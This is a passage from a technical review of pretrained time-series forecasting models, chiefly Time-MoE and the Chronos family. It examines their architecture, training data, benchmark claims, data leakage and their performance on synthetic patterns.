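Left alone, a router tends to collapse. An expert that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more tokens, improves faster because of them and then receives even more, while the others hardly train. Shi and colleagues counter this with an auxiliary loss:

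balancing loss = 8 × (f_1 × r_1 + f_2 × r_2 + ... + f_8 × r_8)

Here f_i is the share of all selections that went to expert i, and r_i is the expert's average score. If the router uses the experts evenly, every f and r is 1/8 and the loss is 8 × 8 × 1/64 = 1. If it sends everything to the same two experts with scores of 0.5 each, the loss is 8 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 4.

The balancing loss is added to the training loss with a weight of 0.02, so a full collapse adds 0.06 compared with even use of the experts. That is about half the loss of 0.125 for a forecast that misses by half a standard deviation.

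Balancing does not always stop the router from collapsing onto one expert. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, attached five expert output modules to pretrained forecasters. When they also trained part of the pretrained network, the router often settled on a single expert in models that normalise each series internally with learned parameters. Balancing losses and similar remedies achieved only about 11% of the accuracy gain that came from giving the router the raw values. The researchers argue that normalisation removes the level and spread of a series, which the router needs to tell a calm series from a volatile one.

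Time-MoE was not among the six models tested. Like Moirai, which did not collapse in those tests, it rescales its input without learned parameters. But Time-MoE's router lacks information about the original level and volatility of a series, so its experts cannot specialise in expensive or cheap markets, or in volatile or calm series, unless the shapes of the curves also differ.

### Four output heads and a greedy rule

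After the last layer, four output heads convert the final token's vector into forecasts of the next 1, 8, 32 and 64 steps. Each head is a single matrix. In the smallest model, the vector has 384 numbers, and the 8-step head multiplies it by an 8 × 384 matrix to forecast the next eight prices.

Training scores all four heads at every position with the Huber loss. For an error e, in standard deviations, the loss is

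- ½ × e², if e is at most δ in size;
- δ × (|e| − ½ × δ), if it is larger.

The released code sets δ to 2. A forecast that misses the 1,100-euro spike by 50 standard deviations has a loss of 98, compared with 1,250 for half the squared error. A few spikes therefore cannot dominate training. The loss also pulls the forecast towards a value between the mean and the median. The total training loss is this loss averaged over the four heads, plus 0.02 times the balancing loss.

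Time-MoE uses a greedy rule to forecast any number of steps. It picks the output head with the longest horizon that does not exceed the steps still needed, appends that head's predictions to the context as if they were observed prices, and repeats.

- For 24 hours, the 32-step head is too long, so the model runs the 8-step head three times.
- For 720 hours, it runs the 64-step head 11 times, which covers 704 hours, and then the 8-step head twice. That makes 13 passes.
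- For 63 hours, it needs one pass of 32, three of 8 and seven of 1, or 11 passes in all. A 64-hour forecast needs one.

Shi and colleagues mention ensemble learning across the heads, but under this rule each future value comes from exactly one head, with no averaging.

Each extra pass takes earlier forecasts, including their errors, as input. Shi and colleagues retrained the smallest model with fewer heads and measured its average error on 96-step forecasts across the six benchmarks. The pass counts below follow from the greedy rule.

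| Heads | Passes for 96 steps | Average MSE | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 32, 64 | 2 | 0.262 | 0.095 |
| 1, 8, 32 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| 1, 8 | 12 | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 1 | 96 | 1.382 | 2.834 |

Forecasting one step at a time raised the error much more on some datasets than on others. On one set of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, the error rose more than tenfold, from 0.201 to 2.320, but on global temperatures it nearly doubled.

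A version with only the 32-step head scored 0.269, slightly better than the version with heads of 1, 8 and 32 steps, which needs the same three passes. This suggests that the gain from four heads comes mostly from the 64-step head, which saves a pass, rather than from training on several horizons at once. The manager could likewise ask for 32 hours and discard the last eight, which takes one pass instead of three. Nobody has published a test of this, so she should check it on past days first.

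### Three sizes, two of them released

| | Base | Large | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Numbers per vector | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Total parameters | 113 million | 453 million | 2.4 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 50 million | 200 million | 1.1 billion |
| Weights released | yes | yes | no |

For each token, the router selects two of the eight routed experts in each layer, but about 45% of the model's parameters are active. This is because the attention layers and the shared expert run for every token, and in the released code the shared expert is twice as wide as each routed expert. The six idle experts in each layer make up the inactive parameters, about 63 million in the base model.

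Shi and colleagues released the base and large weights in October 2024. The download names give the active parameter count, so *Model Card for TimeMoE* lists "TimeMoE-50M" at 113 million parameters in total. Ultra has the lowest average zero-shot MSE in the paper, but users cannot download it. It is no longer the largest model of its kind. *Timer-S1*, which reuses Time-MoE's sparse blocks, has 8.3 billion parameters, though only 0.75 billion are active per token.

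All three sizes are small by the standards of language models. Ultra runs on a consumer graphics card with less than 8 GB of memory, and the two smaller models were designed for ordinary processors. Shi and colleagues trained all three on 128 high-end GPUs in 16-bit precision, which used 20% less memory than 32-bit with almost no loss of accuracy (an average MSE of 0.262, against 0.261).

### What the experts add

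The main ablations also use the base model and 96-step forecasts on the six benchmarks.

| Version | Average MSE |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.262 |
| Squared-error loss instead of Huber | 0.267 |
| Only the 32-step head | 0.269 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers instead of experts | 0.272 |
| Experts without the balancing loss | 0.275 |

The experts lowered the error by just under 4%. It fell on all six datasets, though on the weather data it fell only from 0.163 to 0.160. Without the balancing loss, the version with experts did worse than the version without them, because the router collapsed and the layer shrank to a small feed-forward network. The paper gives a single figure for each version, so the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

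The number of active experts per token has little effect on accuracy. The error was 0.264 with one active expert, 0.262 with two or four, and 0.269 with all eight, which also made the model slower. Two is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed.

All six benchmarks consist of physical measurements, four from electricity transformers, one from a weather station and one from temperatures around the world. The ablations are therefore weak evidence about forecasting prices, sales or disease.

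For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained three dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. They report that Time-MoE cut training costs by 78% and inference costs by 39% on average. The sparse models were more accurate than dense ones trained on the same amount of data, and both kinds improved with more data. The cost figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain where the saving comes from. It describes each dense layer as having as many parameters as the sparse layer has active ones, so the two should need about the same amount of arithmetic. A buyer comparing hardware costs should therefore time the models directly.

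### Time-300B: mostly weather

Shi and colleagues assembled their training data, Time-300B, from public collections and made it free to download. It has 48 million series and 309 billion values.

| Field | Values | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 279.7 billion | 90.5% |
| Energy | 16.0 billion | 5.2% |
| Synthetic | 9.2 billion | 3.0% |
| Transport | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Web | 1.8 billion | 0.6% |
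| Sales | 26.4 million | 0.008% |
| Other | 20.3 million | 0.006% |
| Healthcare | 471,040 | 0.0002% |
| Finance | 413,696 | 0.0001% |

Three climate sources supply 273 billion of the values: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather; CMIP6, the output of climate simulations; and the hourly WeatherBench record that also dominates Chronos's training data. Most of the energy data, 15.1 billion values, is hourly electricity use in buildings. The other energy datasets mainly record consumption, solar output and wind power, and none appears to be a dataset of electricity prices.

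The labels for the small fields fit their data only loosely. More than a third of "finance" is tourism counts, and the rest includes exchange rates, bitcoin and economic indicators. More than half of "healthcare" is influenza surveillance in the United States. The synthetic series come from the Chronos team's TSMixup and KernelSynth, so Time-MoE has trained on blends of Chronos's training data. Anyone checking for leakage should therefore look through the training data lists of both models.

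The training mix differed from these shares. Shi and colleagues thinned out the largest weather datasets, used about 117 billion values, and filled each batch with a fixed proportion from each field, though the paper does not list the proportions. Finance and healthcare may therefore have had far more weight than the table suggests, but a higher weight only means that the model trained on the same few values more often. The entire finance collection would fill a tenth of one batch of about 4 million values, and training ran for 100,000 batches.

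When Time-MoE forecasts an exchange rate or hospital admissions, it probably relies almost entirely on patterns from weather, energy and traffic, though this is an inference because the paper has no test that isolates this. Daily and yearly cycles should carry over well, but the training data has few examples like the sudden jumps of a market or the rise and fall of an epidemic. Still, scarce examples do not guarantee poor forecasts, since Chronos-2 did nearly as well when it trained on synthetic series alone.

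The cleaning procedure may matter too. It scans each series in windows of 128 values and discards a window if more than 20% of its values are zero or more than 20% of its steps show no change. This removes data from faulty sensors and filled-in gaps, but it would also remove real runs of zeros, such as solar output at night or sales of a slow-moving spare part. One collection of car-part sales has 816 values left after cleaning. Time-MoE has therefore probably had little training on series with many zeros, so retailers should test it on their slow-moving products before relying on it for them.

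### One number per step, one series at a time

Time-MoE gives a single number for each future hour, while all three Chronos models give the manager a range. With Time-MoE she would have to build a range herself, for example by running the model on many past days and measuring its errors. A simple range of this kind has the same width on a calm Sunday as in a cold, windless week.

Scores for probabilistic forecasts reflect this limit. If a model gives the same number for every quantile, its doubled quantile loss, averaged over the levels 0.1 to 0.9, equals its absolute error, so it gets no credit for conveying uncertainty. *This Time is Different* (2025), a study of forecasting for computer system metrics, found that the ranking of Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt on database metrics depends on the score used. The base Time-MoE had a better MASE than Chronos-Bolt (0.714 against 0.757, where a naive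 forecast scores 1) but a much worse CRPS (0.618 against 0.441).

Time-MoE also treats each series separately. Given prices and wind output together, it forecasts prices only from past prices and wind only from past wind. Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt work the same way, whereas Chronos-2 can use tomorrow's wind forecast. Shi and colleagues still list covariate support for Time-MoE as future work. Until it is added, the manager's price forecasts for a windy day and a still day will differ only if the recent prices differ.

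## What the published zero-shot scores show

The Chronos and Time-MoE teams both reported that their models do well on datasets the models never trained on. Each team chose the datasets and compiled the comparison itself. Unless the text names an outside tester, every score in this section comes from a comparison that a model's own team compiled.

### Chronos on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Ansari and colleagues tested the original Chronos on 42 datasets in two groups. Chronos trained on the 15 datasets in Benchmark I, except for their final values, which the team held back for scoring. It did not train on any of the 27 datasets in Benchmark II, so only Benchmark II measures zero-shot accuracy.

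The table gives the geometric mean of each model's error relative to seasonal naive, so lower is better. PatchTST, TFT, N-HiTS and N-BEATS are neural networks that the team trained separately on each dataset. SCUM is an average of several simple statistical models.

| Model | Benchmark I, quantile loss | Benchmark I, MASE | Benchmark II, quantile loss | Benchmark II, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 Large | 0.564 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.823 |
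| Chronos-T5 Base | 0.580 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.832 |
| Chronos-T5 Small | 0.603 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| TFT | 0.734 | 0.939 | 0.639 | 0.847 |
| PatchTST | 0.601 | 0.740 | 0.684 | 0.810 |
| N-HiTS | 0.656 | 0.854 | 0.672 | 0.830 |
| N-BEATS | 0.664 | 0.861 | 0.681 | 0.835 |
| SCUM | 1.060 | 0.940 | 0.728 | 0.838 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.876 | 0.941 | 0.761 | 0.908 |

On Benchmark I, the largest Chronos model's error was about 6% lower than that of PatchTST, the best of the trained networks, on both quantile loss and MASE. On Benchmark II, it was about level with the best network, trailing by 1% on one score and 2% on the other. TFT came first on quantile loss, followed by three Chronos models, and PatchTST came first on MASE, followed by Chronos-T5 Large.

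Familiarity with the data could explain the change, but so could Benchmark II being harder for every model. Eight of its 27 datasets are quarterly or yearly, and most of those series are short, while Benchmark I has no quarterly or yearly datasets. Nothing in the results separates the two explanations, but a buyer with a new series should look at Benchmark II either way.

Matching the best network is valuable because forecasters don't know beforehand which network will be best. TFT ranked first on quantile loss but ninth on MASE, while PatchTST ranked first on MASE but eighth on quantile loss. Chronos-T5 Large ranked second on both without any training on the target data.

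### How firm the Chronos result is

The team scored one forecast per series, covering its final stretch of values. For the Australian electricity demand dataset, that means one day (48 half-hours) in each of five states. On that day, Chronos-T5 Large had a MASE of 1.333, worse than seasonal naive (1.253) and far worse than N-HiTS (0.794). This dataset counts as much in the average as a dataset of 24,000 quarterly series.

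Some individual datasets show the opposite result. On 107 monthly indicators of the US economy, Chronos-T5 Large scored 0.500, better than the best trained network, DeepAR, at 0.621. AutoARIMA, which automatically chooses and fits an ARIMA model for each series, did better than both, with 0.473.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. If one ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks, SCUM, the statistical ensemble, comes first on MASE, just ahead of PatchTST, and Chronos-T5 Large is third. A model improves its geometric mean by winning by a wide margin and its average rank by often finishing near the top. Chronos beats SCUM on point forecasts only when the scores are averaged with the geometric mean.

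Ansari and colleagues also left the rival networks at their default settings, did not tune them for any dataset, and limited training to four hours. An expert could probably get better results from them. The later Chronos-2 paper offers some evidence for this, with new scores on the same 27 datasets after up to 24 hours of training. TFT's skill score on MASE rose from 15.3% in the first paper to 19.2%, and DeepAR's rose from 15.7% to 18.4%, but PatchTST's fell from 19.0% to 17.7%. The original Chronos-T5 Large scored 17.7%, which would put it level with PatchTST and behind TFT and DeepAR on the newer results. This comparison is approximate because the scores come from two papers.

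### Time-MoE's averages

Shi and colleagues compared Time-MoE with other pretrained models, including Moment (2024), Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM. They tested each model on six datasets at four horizons (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps) and averaged its 24 results.

| Model | Average MSE | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE Ultra (not released) | 0.322 | 0.372 |
| Time-MoE Large | 0.336 | 0.380 |
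| Time-MoE Base | 0.336 | 0.384 |
| Moirai-base | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| Moirai-small | 0.349 | 0.377 |
| Moirai-large | 0.359 | 0.373 |
| TimesFM (five datasets) | 0.396 | 0.413 |
| Chronos-large | 0.416 | 0.405 |
| Moment | 0.461 | 0.454 |

The headline claim is that Time-MoE cut average error by more than 20% relative to its most competitive rivals. That figure matches the average of three comparisons with the largest rival models, in which Shi and colleagues report reductions of 23% against Chronos-large, 30% against Moment and 11% against Moirai-large. But the smaller Moirai-base did better than Moirai-large. Time-MoE Ultra's MSE is 7% lower than Moirai-base's, and its MAE is slightly higher.

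The Time-MoE models available for download compare even less favourably, because the team never released Ultra. The two released versions have an MSE 3% lower than Moirai-base's but an MAE 3 to 4% higher. All three Moirai models have a lower MAE than either version.

Shi and colleagues left TimesFM out of the weather test because it had trained on that dataset, so its average covers only the other five. Leaving out weather raises the average because it is one of the easier datasets, with the second-lowest MSE of the six for Time-MoE Ultra. On the same five datasets, Ultra's average MSE is about 0.336, which is 15% lower than TimesFM's. The difference between the averages in the table is 19%.

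The introduction of the Time-MoE paper also gives a 24% reduction, but that figure is for models the team fine-tuned on the target datasets, so it is not a zero-shot result.

Four of the six datasets, which make up two-thirds of each average, are hourly and 15-minute readings from electricity transformers at two stations in China. The comparison also has no seasonal naive row, so it shows which pretrained model did best but not whether any of them improved on copying yesterday's values.

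### Unequal conditions in the Time-MoE comparison

Time-MoE's context grew with the horizon, from 512 past values for a 96-step forecast to 3,072 for a 720-step forecast. The original Chronos was trained on contexts of 512 values and horizons of 64 steps, so a 720-step forecast is about 11 times as long as its training horizon. Ansari and colleagues chose 64 because it was longer than every horizon in their tests.

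If these conditions explained the whole gap, it should shrink at the shortest horizon, where Time-MoE had no more context than Chronos can use. The averages below are calculated from the individual results that Shi and colleagues published.

| Horizon | Past values read by Time-MoE | Time-MoE Ultra, MSE | Chronos-large, MSE | Time-MoE's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 512 | 0.249 | 0.306 | 19% |
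| 192 | 1,024 | 0.289 | 0.370 | 22% |
| 336 | 2,048 | 0.339 | 0.431 | 21% |
| 720 | 3,072 | 0.414 | 0.560 | 26% |

The gap grows, but most of it is already there at 96 steps, so longer context explains only a small part of it. The horizon may still matter, because even 96 steps is longer than Chronos's training horizon and the comparison has no results at 64 steps or fewer. These results are of little use to the factory manager, who wants a 24-hour forecast.

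The choice of metric also explains much of the gap between the two models. Time-MoE Ultra's MSE is 23% lower than Chronos-large's, but its MAE is only 8% lower. If Chronos was scored on its median forecast, as is usual, the MSE comparison put Chronos at a disadvantage, because the median minimizes expected absolute error, not squared error.

The gap also varies widely between datasets. On the 15-minute readings from one transformer station, Time-MoE Ultra's MSE was 36% lower than Chronos-large's. On the 15-minute readings from the other, it was only 2% lower, but Chronos-large did better at 96 and 720 steps. A single average doesn't show this variation, and two stations are too few to show which result is typical.

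An old software error can also distort comparisons with Chronos. Ansari and colleagues discovered that their code converted each token back to the bin next to the correct one. The trained models were fine, and correcting the code improved their scores significantly. Any study that ran Chronos with the uncorrected code understates its performance.

### Documented cases of leakage

Leakage can raise the score of the model under test or of its rivals, so the direction of the bias depends on which models trained on benchmark data. In the Chronos paper, some of the leakage favored Chronos's rivals. Moirai had trained on many of the datasets in Benchmark II, and some other pretrained models had trained on the actual test values of datasets in Benchmark I. Chronos still beat Moirai on both benchmarks, which makes its lead over Moirai more convincing.

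A model can also be tuned to the target data in a less obvious way, without changing its parameters. When Ansari and colleagues ran Moirai, they chose its patch length separately for each dataset, using whichever length worked best on held-out data from that dataset. This too favoured Moirai.

*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Amazon) sets a standard that would exclude both cases. It requires that training and test data share no series, segment or time window, and that developers choose all settings using training data alone. The model must also forecast each target series separately, using only that series's past. Chronos-2 does not meet this last condition when it uses covariates, although most people would still call its forecast zero-shot.

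Benchmark II fails the time-window condition. For example, its Covid Deaths test falls in 2020, while Chronos trained on Wikipedia page views from 2007 to 2022, though page views probably wouldn't help much with forecasting death counts. The benchmark's Australian weather dataset, which has daily rainfall and temperature from weather stations, is a closer match to the training data. Chronos trained on another collection of daily Australian station data, with temperatures and rain forecasts from 2015 to 2017, and on a global weather record that runs to 2018. If the periods overlap, the model may have trained on the same heatwaves it later had to forecast.

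Time-MoE raises the same question for a larger part of its benchmark. Shi and colleagues state that none of their six test datasets was in the training data. But about 90% of the training values describe weather and climate, and two of the six test datasets cover weather at one station and temperatures around the world. Whether this counts as leakage depends on whether the training and test data cover overlapping years. Even if they don't, these two test datasets are similar to most of the training data.

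Chronos-2 may also have trained on some of its test data. Its training data included 5,166 solar power series, which the first Chronos paper describes as US data for 2006. The fev-bench tasks include daily and weekly forecasts for 137 solar series that are one year long. If those 137 are a subset of the 5,166, Chronos-2 trained on the test values at a finer time resolution. This would affect only two of the 100 tasks, so it could hardly change the overall ranking, but comparing dataset names would not reveal the overlap.

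Leakage probably does not account for most of the general models' accuracy, because models trained on no real data also do well. The version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series had a skill score of 32.9% on fev-bench, higher than the 30.3% of TimesFM-2.5, the strongest rival on that score. Oreshkin and colleagues trained networks on about a billion simulated series and tested them on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks from many fields. The networks beat AutoARIMA, even though the simulator generates its data from the same family of models that AutoARIMA fits. On a set of business and economic series with less noise, the results were mixed and AutoARIMA remained very strong.

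Artificial training data do not remove every source of bias. Ansari and colleagues compared patch sizes, learning rates and mixtures of training data on the same three benchmarks they used for the final results. If those comparisons guided the design, the model fits the benchmarks slightly better than it would fit new data.

### Scoring models on data newer than they are

Benchmarks such as TIME and LiveHouse-TS address the problem of test data appearing in training data by scoring models on data newer than the models. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so no version from that month can have been trained on electricity prices from December 2026. This works even when a developer does not disclose the training data.

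The protection is partial because new values often continue an old series, and a model that trained on the earlier part still has an advantage. It is also temporary, because later models can train on this year's test data, so the organisers have to keep collecting more. A few months of new data may also cover only one season or one unusual market, which makes the ranking noisier than one based on many years of history. A fair reading would combine the two kinds of benchmark and give more trust to a model that ranks well on both.

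### Chronos-2 against specialised models

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on three benchmarks, and the table gives skill scores. "Best task-specific model" means the best of the statistical methods, decision-tree methods (including CatBoost) and neural networks that they fitted to each task.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Chronos-2 | Best other pretrained model | Best task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
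| fev-bench (100 tasks) | point | 35.5% | 30.3% (TimesFM-2.5) | 23.7% (CatBoost) |
| fev-bench | probabilistic | 47.3% | 42.6% (TiRex) | 32.2% (TFT) |
| Benchmark II (27 tasks) | point | 26.5% | 23.3% (TimesFM-2.5) | 19.6% (statistical ensemble) |
| Benchmark II | probabilistic | 46.6% | 42.4% (TimesFM-2.5) | 36.2% (TFT) |
| GIFT-Eval (97 tasks) | point | 30.2% | 29.5% (TimesFM-2.5) | 15.1% (PatchTST) |
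| GIFT-Eval | probabilistic | 51.4% | 51.0% (TimesFM-2.5) | 41.3% (PatchTST) |

On fev-bench, Chronos-2's point error is 64.5% of seasonal naive's and CatBoost's is 76.3%. Their skill scores, which are measured against seasonal naive, differ by 11.8 points, but Chronos-2's error is 15% lower than CatBoost's. For probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2's error is 22% lower than TFT's.

This comparison tests the specialised models under better conditions than the first Chronos paper did. The team tuned the tree methods for each task, gave the networks up to 24 hours of training, and refitted every model for each test period. Most tasks also have several test periods, up to 20, instead of one. The lead over models fitted to each task is therefore much stronger evidence than the near-tie of 2024. However, those models are general methods that software fitted automatically. The tables do not include,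 for example, an electricity-price model that a specialist has developed over years.

The statistical ensemble failed to produce forecasts for 11 fev-bench tasks, so the team gave it the seasonal naive forecast's score on those. Its skill score works out to about 17% on the 89 tasks it finished, compared with 15.7% overall, so the failures do not explain the gap between its score and that of Chronos-2.

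A few very bad forecasts can also drag down a skill score. AutoETS, which fits exponential smoothing models automatically, has a probabilistic skill score of −649% on GIFT-Eval, but it did not do that much worse than seasonal naive on a typical task. It had the lower error in nearly a fifth of its head-to-head comparisons, close to seasonal naive's own rate of 22%. A claim to beat statistical methods by hundreds of points would therefore be true but of little use for judging typical performance.

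Ansari and colleagues also report a measure called improvability, the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if one could pick the best model for each task in hindsight. On fev-bench, it is 4.5% for Chronos-2's point forecasts and 10.5% for the next best model's. This is the most useful figure for someone who will use one model for everything.

Chronos-2 was also faster. Its median time per fev-bench task, including any training, was 0.8 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for CatBoost and almost 14 minutes for TFT.

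### The lead over other pretrained models

Chronos-2's lead over other pretrained models is smaller and depends on the benchmark. On fev-bench, it leads TimesFM-2.5 by 5.2 points. Group attention, which lets the model use covariates and related series, accounts for 4.1 of those points, so the lead would be about one point without it. Many fev-bench tasks have covariates, whereas GIFT-Eval consists mainly of single series. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 leads TimesFM-2.5 by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance. The ability to use covariates is a reason to prefer Chronos-2 for a manager who has a good wind forecast, but not for one who has only past prices.

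Amazon made two of the three benchmarks, and seven of the eight people who wrote the fev-bench paper also worked on Chronos-2. This does not make the results wrong, and the data and rules are public. But people tend to build benchmarks around the problems they are trying to solve, and models that use covariates have an advantage on fev-bench. GIFT-Eval is a better check in this respect because it comes from the Salesforce team that built Moirai. Chronos-2 beat Moirai-2.0 there by 3 points on both scores.

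The overall fev-bench score also depends on the mix of tasks. Fifteen of the 100 tasks come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and only five involve forecasting electricity prices. All tasks count equally, so a model could do poorly on all five price tasks and lose little of its score.

When Chronos-2 came out, it was reasonable to call it the most accurate pretrained forecaster. The rivals in these tables include TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Toto-1.0. By late 2026, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, Toto 2.0, Timestral and t0-beta match or pass Chronos-2. This does not affect its lead over models fitted to each task, and the newer models strengthen the general case for pretrained forecasters.

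### Time-MoE outside its own paper

Ansari and colleagues ran nine other pretrained models alongside Chronos-2 on fev-bench, but not Time-MoE, which is also missing from their Benchmark II and GIFT-Eval tables. These papers therefore do not allow a direct comparison of the two models.

Moirai allows an indirect comparison between Time-MoE and Chronos-2. On the six datasets that Shi and colleagues chose, the released Time-MoE models were roughly level with Moirai, slightly better on MSE and slightly worse on MAE. On fev-bench, Moirai-1.1 had a point skill score of 20.1%, and Chronos-2's error was 19% lower than Moirai-1.1's. If Time-MoE were also level with Moirai on fev-bench, it would be well behind Chronos-2 and probably behind CatBoost. That assumption is very uncertain, because the six datasets are all physical measurements and fev-bench consists mostly of other kinds of data.

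The team behind Toto, a rival model, published one of the few Time-MoE results that didn't come from Time-MoE's own makers. In their test on database metrics, Time-MoE's base model beat Chronos-Bolt on point forecasts but clearly lost on probabilistic ones. A forecaster choosing between Time-MoE and Chronos-2 would have to run both on her own past data.

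## Patterns the models can and cannot continue

Benchmark averages don't show which kinds of series a model forecasts well. Real data make this hard to find out, because a series of electricity prices mixes trend, daily cycles and noise, and nobody knows what the best possible forecast would have been. Researchers also test models on artificial series generated from a formula, so that they know the correct continuation. A model can continue a sine wave perfectly and still forecast prices badly, but failing on a sine wave is a weakness that anyone choosing a model should know about.

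### The original Chronos on simple patterns

Ansari and colleagues generated synthetic series to test the 200-million-parameter Chronos-T5. For pure noise, the best forecast is a flat line with a range as wide as the noise, and the model's 80% range matched the true one. The model also accurately continued a linear trend, a sine wave, a sum of three seasonal cycles, and a linear trend added to or multiplied by a sine wave.

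Chronos did poorly on exponential growth. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of it, and they suggest taking logarithms before forecasting. For example, if weekly cases run 100, 200, 400, 800, their natural logarithms are 4.61, 5.30, 5.99 and 6.68, a straight line that rises by 0.69 a week. Extending that line gives 7.38 for the next week, which converts back to 1,600 cases. Forecast quantiles can be converted back in the same way, because taking logarithms keeps values in the same order. The method needs positive values, since zero has no logarithm.

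Chronos-T5 also flattens trends when the context is short. When it was given 120 months of airline passenger numbers, its median forecast for the next two years levelled off, although the numbers had been climbing. With all 144 months of the record, it followed the trend more closely. This second forecast runs past the end of the record, so readers can judge its shape but not its accuracy.

The hardest of these tests used autoregressive processes, written AR(p), in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus random noise. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos with the true formula, an AR model of the correct order fitted to the series, and AutoARIMA, which has to choose the order itself. Both fitted models had a lower MSE than Chronos on AR(1) and AR(2). On AR(3) and AR(4), Chronos beat AutoARIMA and roughly matched the fitted model of the correct order. This is probably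 because a fitted model has to estimate more weights from the same data as the order rises, while Chronos isn't fitted to the series. The paper shows individual forecasts rather than averages over many series, so the close rankings could easily change with another sample.

### Two failures caused by rounding

The way Chronos-T5 scales a series and rounds it into 4,094 bins causes two failures, which anyone can check by arithmetic.

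The first problem affects series that are mostly zero. If a spare part sells one unit every 20 days, the scale, or average absolute value, is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. The largest value the model can express is then 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, so no forecast can reach a full unit. This ceiling also distorts the sales in the context. A sale of 1 becomes 20 after scaling, which is beyond the last bin, so the network receives it as 0.75. The ceiling falls to 0.3 with one sale every 50 days, but rises to 1.5 with one every 10 days, which is high enough to avoid the problem.

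Chronos rounds values to bins that widen with the average level of a series, so it loses detail in series that vary little around a high level. For a sine wave that moves between 49 and 51, the scale is 50 and neighbouring bins are 30 × 50 ÷ 4,093 = 0.37 apart, so the network receives the smooth curve as only seven distinct levels. Around a level of 1, the bins would be 0.007 apart. The choice of unit can also matter. A room at 20 degrees Celsius gives bins about 0.15 degrees apart, but recording the same temperature as 293 kelvin gives bins more than 2 degrees apart, which would erase most of the room's daily cycle. Ansari and colleagues suggest standardising such a series first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

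Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 do not use bins, so they have neither limit. The scaling in Chronos-2 (Ansari et al.) handles both examples. The spare part has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so a sale becomes 4.4 after standardising and 2.2 after the inverse hyperbolic sine, and the scaling sets no upper limit. For the sine wave, it subtracts the level of 50 and keeps the full shape. Time-MoE does not round values either, so it avoids both problems too. Users of the original Chronos should check for both.

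### SynTSBench: trends and cycles

*SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both model families zero-shot on the same artificial data. Its "Chronos" is the base version of Chronos-Bolt, and its Time-MoE is the larger of the two released models. Each model received 512 past values and forecast the next 96. The trend test uses eleven curves, including straight lines, exponentials and S-curves. The periodic test uses ten, from single sine waves to square waves. The table gives the MSE on normalised data.

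| Pattern | Chronos-Bolt | Time-MoE | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 0.0002 | 30.99 | 0.93 |
| Periodic series | 0.53 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| Mixed patterns, single series | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Mixed patterns, linked series | 0.78 | 2.08 | 1.86 |

Chronos-Bolt was almost perfect on trends and Time-MoE was good on cycles, but each did badly on the other pattern. Always predicting the mean of a normalised series gives an MSE of about 1, so with an MSE of 0.53, Chronos-Bolt accounted for only about half of the variation, even though the series had no noise.

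Tan and colleagues credit Chronos's generalisation to the random curves from Gaussian processes in its training data. This cannot be the full explanation, because Time-MoE also trained on curves from the same generator, though they made up a smaller share of its data. The weather records that dominate Time-MoE's training data are also consistent with the difference between the models, since they contain many cycles but rarely show a steep trend.

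Time-MoE's trend score also makes its typical forecast look worse than it is. Its MSE is 31 but its MAE is only 1.5, so a few very large errors account for most of the MSE. If one of the eleven curves caused all the error, that curve would have an MSE of 341 and an MAE of 16.7. This is plausible because the MAE would be slightly below the square root of the MSE, which is 18.5. The most likely source is the exponential curve. It was the only trend on which any of the fifteen networks that Tan and colleagues trained had an MSE above 0.05, and one of them reached 8.5.

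A third possible cause is the test code. Users of Time-MoE have to rescale each context themselves, and Tan and colleagues normalised their data but do not mention this step. After a single normalisation, a sine wave stays centred on zero throughout but the last part of a rising curve does not, so without rescaling the model would receive values far from anything in its training. That would produce the split in the table, with good results on cycles and terrible ones on trends. This is a guess, but anyone who wants to use Time-MoE on a growing series can test it in minutes.

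Chronos-Bolt continues cycles poorly, whereas Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-T5 continued sine waves well. The horizon may be responsible. Chronos-Bolt was trained on horizons of up to 64 steps, so a 96-step forecast requires a second pass that treats the first forecast as data. Some of the waves are also slow. One has a period of 200 steps, so the context holds only two and a half cycles. The factory manager's forecast is much easier, with a 24-hour cycle, a 24-hour horizon and weeks of context.

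The mixed patterns imitate real data such as retail sales, network traffic and temperature readings, and Chronos-Bolt had the lowest error of the three on both kinds. Its lead over Time-MoE on the single series is much smaller than one would expect from the trend scores, because real-looking series rarely consist of one steep trend. Both models were well behind networks trained on the task. On the nine single-series datasets, the best trained networks had an average MSE of about 0.21. Randomness in the data keeps any model from getting below about 0.16. The trained networks received only 96 past values, so the general-purpose models' longer context did not make up for their lack of training on the task.

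### SimpleTimeBench: a pull towards the mean

SynTSBench appeared too early to include Chronos-2. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested it together with Moirai and Toto on a suite of their own called SimpleTimeBench. The suite draws series from 28 processes:

- four deterministic trends, such as a line, a staircase and an exponential;
- six periodic patterns;
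- three waves whose size or speed changes over time;
- nine kinds of independent random noise;
- six random processes with memory, such as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.

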